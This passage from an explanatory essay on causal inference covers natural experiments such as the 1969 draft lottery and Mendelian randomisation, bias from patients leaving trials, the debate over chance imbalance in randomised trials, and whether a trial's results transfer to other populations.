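The same calculation works when chance assigns something outside an experiment. In December 1969 the US government drew birth dates at random to set the order in which it would draft young men. Veterans differ from other men in many ways, partly because the army rejected men in poor health, but men with low lottery numbers should not differ systematically from men with high ones. Suppose that 35% of men with low numbers served and 20% of men with high numbers, and that men with low numbers later earned $300 a year less on average. Dividing $300 by the 15-percentage-point difference in service gives an average loss of $2,000 a year for men who served only because of their number. The economist Joshua Angrist used the lottery to estimate that white veterans were still earning about 15% less than comparable non-veterans in the early 1980s.

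The method works only if the lottery number affects earnings through military service and in no other way. This would fail if men with low numbers stayed at university to postpone the draft, since the extra education could raise their earnings. The draw must also be fair. In 1969 officials did not mix the capsules containing the birth dates well, so men born late in the year tended to get low numbers. Month of birth could then be a common cause of the number and later earnings, for example by affecting the age at which a child starts school.

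Inheritance also involves random assignment, because a parent with two versions of a gene passes on one or the other with equal probability, whatever the child's later circumstances. A variant on chromosome 15 makes smokers smoke more, so among smokers it acts like a random assignment to heavier smoking. Using the variant to test whether smoking causes lung cancer assumes that it affects lung cancer only through smoking. That could be false if the variant also affects lung cancer in another way, or if people usually inherit it with a neighbouring variant that does. Ancestry can also be a common cause, if the variant is more common in a population that has more of the disease for other reasons. Comparing siblings deals with this problem, because they have the same parents and their genetic differences come from random inheritance.

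People who never smoke provide a check, much as the placebo group did for clofibrate. The combined analysis that Hjelmborg and colleagues cite found no effect of the variant in never-smokers. Economists who use the draft lottery can make a similar check on men who were too old for it.

### Patients who leave a trial

Even an analysis by assigned group can go wrong if patients drop out and the investigators count only those who remain. Suppose a drug has unpleasant side effects but no effect on death. The drug and placebo groups each contain 500 frail patients, of whom 30% will die, and 500 robust ones, of whom 10% will die. Nobody leaves the placebo group, so its death rate is 20%. In the drug group, 200 frail patients leave because of the side effects. Among the 800 who remain, 90 frail and 50 robust patients die, a rate of 17.5%, so the drug wrongly appears to prevent deaths.

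Both the drug and the patient's frailty affect whether the patient stays in the trial. Staying is therefore a collider, and the drug and frailty are negatively correlated among patients who stay.

In the Coronary Drug Project, 7.4% of the surviving men on clofibrate and 8.0% of those on the placebo had stopped attending by August 1974. The investigators found out whether all but one of these men were alive a year later, so dropout cannot have distorted the comparison of deaths. Outcomes that no register records, such as angina, are much harder to trace.

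### The dispute over chance imbalance

Even if everyone takes the assigned treatment and nobody drops out, the two groups can still differ by chance. In *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, Worrall (2002) criticises the philosopher Ron Giere's claim that randomised groups are automatically controlled for all other factors, even unsuspected ones. Building on work by Peter Urbach, Worrall accepts that a serious imbalance in any one factor is unlikely. But he argues that because there are indefinitely many factors, the chance that at least one is out of balance is, for all anyone knows, high. In *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*, Fuller (2018) calculates that if each independent cause has a 95% chance of being balanced, the chance that 14 of them are all balanced is 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, and most diseases have more than 14 causes.

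The arithmetic is right, but researchers do not need every factor to be balanced. In *There Is Cause to Randomize*, Larroulet Philippi (2022) writes the difference between the groups as

observed difference = effect of treatment + difference in the total effect of all other factors

An excess of smokers in one group can offset an excess of diabetics in the other, so the last term can be small even if many factors are out of balance. Fuller shows that the term can be large even if every factor is balanced. Suppose a disease strikes only people who have two particular proteins, and half of each group has each protein. In the treated group, the same half has both proteins, while in the control group nobody has both. Half of the treated group then falls ill and nobody in the control group does, although the treatment has no effect.

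Senn (2012) explains in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* that researchers can judge the size of the last term without a list of the factors, because the same factors make patients within a group differ from one another. The usual calculation uses this variation to estimate how far apart the two groups could be by chance, so the error estimate already allows for unmeasured imbalance.

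In Senn's example, 29 patients who wet the bed took a drug for 14 days and a placebo for another 14. They averaged 2.17 more dry nights on the drug, with a 95% interval of 0.91 to 3.43. This calculation compares each patient with himself or herself. Had the same figures come from two separate groups of patients, the interval would have been 0.24 to 4.10. The extra width allows for differences between patients that chance might have spread unevenly between the groups. If researchers knew that the groups were perfectly balanced, the wider interval would be wrong.

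Researchers can leave unknown factors to probability, but they should adjust for an important factor once they have seen how it is distributed between the groups. Senn compares a trial to a bet that two dice will total 10, where a red die stands for the patient's prospects and a black die for the treatment. For someone who has not seen the red die, the right probability is 1/12. Someone who has seen it should say 0 if it shows 3 or less and 1/6 otherwise.

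Making a trial larger changes less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a drug adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of heart disease. Without the drug, half the women have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 6%.

| | 20 women in each group | 8,000 women in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference in the share of high-risk women | 16 points | 0.8 points |
| What this adds to or takes from the result | 0.6 points | 0.03 points |
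| Standard error of the result | 6.6 points | 0.33 points |

The large trial is twenty times better balanced, but its standard error is also twenty times smaller, so in both trials the imbalance in this factor amounts to about a tenth of the standard error. The large trial will usually detect a one-point effect, which the small one has almost no chance of detecting. But in either trial a 95% interval should miss the true effect about one time in twenty, and the large trial gives no protection against chance imbalance beyond what its narrower interval already reflects.

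Angus Deaton, an economist, and Cartwright have raised a version of Worrall's worry. They argue that perhaps only one of the billions of base pairs in the human genome matters, and that if it is unbalanced between the trial's groups, the result may be far from the truth. In *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, Senn replies that this assumes a rare event and then treats it as having happened. Six sixes in a row are still rare even if someone asks us to suppose that the first five rolls were sixes. Senn's reply is fair as far as probabilities go, but researchers who run an unlucky trial cannot tell that it was unlucky.

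Maziarz, in *Randomized experiments and causal inference*, reports that Martinez and Teira accepted Worrall's point in 2022 and defended random assignment on other grounds, mainly the efficiency of the estimates and the handling of uncontrolled influences after the fact. Maziarz thinks they conceded too much. He argues that random assignment balances the total influence of the other factors "in the statistical sense", meaning that large differences are unlikely and researchers can calculate how unlikely. Similarly, four tosses of a fair coin give exactly two heads only 6 times in 16, but that is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Maziarz's argument seems right, though Senn says something close to it without using the word "balance", and Worrall could accept it while still objecting to Giere's claim.

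### Whether another method would do as well

Worrall accepts one argument for random assignment, that doctors who choose the treatment may steer certain patients towards it. He calls this argument cast-iron, but says that keeping doctors from knowing who gets which treatment is what really prevents the bias. Otherwise he recommends matching the groups on every factor that might plausibly matter.

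Senn answers that patients arrive one at a time, so the first have often finished before the last enrol, and nobody can sort them into matched groups beforehand. He also argues that hiding the treatment depends on an order nobody can guess, and people are bad at producing one. Fisher noted that if he thought of the queen of diamonds and asked radio listeners to guess the card, more than one in 52 would be right, because people tend to guess red cards. Urbach had suggested letting patients pick their own group without knowing which treatment it would get. The men in the Coronary Drug Project did not know what was in their capsules either, yet how regularly they chose to take them was strongly correlated with their survival. Choosing between two letters probably reveals less about a patient than whether he takes up to nine capsules a day, but a coin toss keeps the patient's choice out of the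 assignment.

Larroulet Philippi points out that matching and random assignment can be combined. Where patients are available in advance, researchers can group them by measured factors and then assign treatments at random within each group, which leaves fewer and usually weaker factors to chance. Worrall's argument gives no reason to skip the random assignment. La Caze, Djulbegovic and Senn (2011), in *What does randomisation achieve?*, add that any other method of assignment would need a more complicated statistical model that is harder to defend.

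In Worrall's best case, random assignment had little to add. More than 80% of newborns with a certain lung condition died under conventional treatment, and a team in Michigan had cut this to under 20% with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Other doctors would not accept the comparison with past patients, so the team ran a randomised trial, reported in 1985. To give fewer babies the treatment they thought worse, they assigned treatments by drawing balls from an urn and added a ball for a treatment whenever it succeeded. The first baby got the machine and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. The next nine or so all got the machine, and by the end all 11 babies on the machine had survived.

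The randomised comparison is very weak because it rests on one baby. After the first success the urn held two balls for the machine and one for conventional treatment, so if the second baby was going to die under either treatment, there was still one chance in three that the death would occur under conventional treatment. But if the old death rate of 80% had applied to the 11 babies on the machine, the chance that all would survive was 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. These babies would have had to be much less ill than earlier ones for that difference to explain their survival. Large effects can be clear without random assignment, as they were for smoking. But the effects of heart drugs are usually smaller than the selection term in the placebo group, and there is no good substitute for random assignment in measuring them.

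### Applying a trial's result elsewhere

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with people outside the trial. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that representing a wider population would take random sampling, which is almost impossible because trials enrol patients as they come to the clinic. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that people trust trials too much, partly for this reason. An estimate can be unbiased for the participants but wrong for other people. They want trials to be one part of a research programme that finds out "why things work".

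The average effect depends on who is in the trial. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 4 points in half the participants and raises it by 4 points in the other half. The average effect is zero, so even a perfect trial would show no average effect. In a hospital where 80% of patients are the kind who benefit, the drug would lower the average risk of death by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 points. In a hospital where only 20% are, it would raise the average risk by 2.4 points. The Women's Health Initiative may be a milder case, since the hazard ratio for heart disease was below 1 in women near menopause and above 1 in women long past it.

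Senn doubts that large opposite effects often average to nothing, because the balance would have to be a coincidence, like the exact cancellation of the contraceptive pill's two effects on thrombosis. He challenges anyone who believes that two fertilisers differ from plot to plot but are equal on average to find a field where this is true. In the discussion of Senn's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman replied that it has never made sense to him to suppose that a treatment has exactly the same effect on everyone. Both points can hold, because exact cancellation is improbable but a small average effect with moderate differences between patients is not. Doctors treating an individual patient could make mistakes in either case.

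The two sides also disagree about a simulation. Deaton and Cartwright drew samples of 50 from a skewed distribution and split each at random many times. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 13.5% of the time. When Senn tried to repeat this, he got 4%. He suspects that they let the treatment's effect vary from person to person, with an average of zero over millions of people. The average in any sample of 50 would then not be zero, and some of the positives would be correct for that sample. If so, Senn is right that the test worked properly for the people in the trial, but those positives would still mislead a doctor with new patients, who cares about the average over the millions.

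Two recent trials of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, show how hard it is to recognise a real difference between places. Omerovic, Råmunddal and colleagues (2026) compare them in *When randomization is not enough*. The trial in Spain and Italy, with 8,505 heart attack patients, found no significant benefit. The trial in Norway and Denmark, with 5,574 patients, found a hazard ratio of 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) for a combination of deaths and other serious events. Omerovic and colleagues follow Cartwright in suggesting that a drug has a stable capacity that shows only in the right surroundings. As possible reasons for the different results, they mention genes that affect how fast people break down the drug, differences in aftercare and the long Nordic winter.

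Omerovic and colleagues admit that these explanations are speculative, and it is not clear that they are needed. The trials' confidence intervals overlap, and the trials mostly used different beta-blockers and counted different sets of events. Pooled analyses found little sign that the effect varied between trials, though with so few trials they could easily have missed such variation. A "positive" trial and a "neutral" one may have estimated the same modest effect, with results that fell on either side of the threshold for significance.

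Senn thinks that a drug's effect usually varies less between groups of patients than it differs from zero, and that with limited money it is often better to test a new drug than to retest an old one on another group. That is a reasonable default for drugs, but it is less safe for job-training schemes or school reforms, which depend on local employers or teachers. According to *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, researchers who want to transfer a result more carefully must measure and adjust for every factor that both changes the treatment's effect and differs between the two populations. Random assignment does not help them find these factors.
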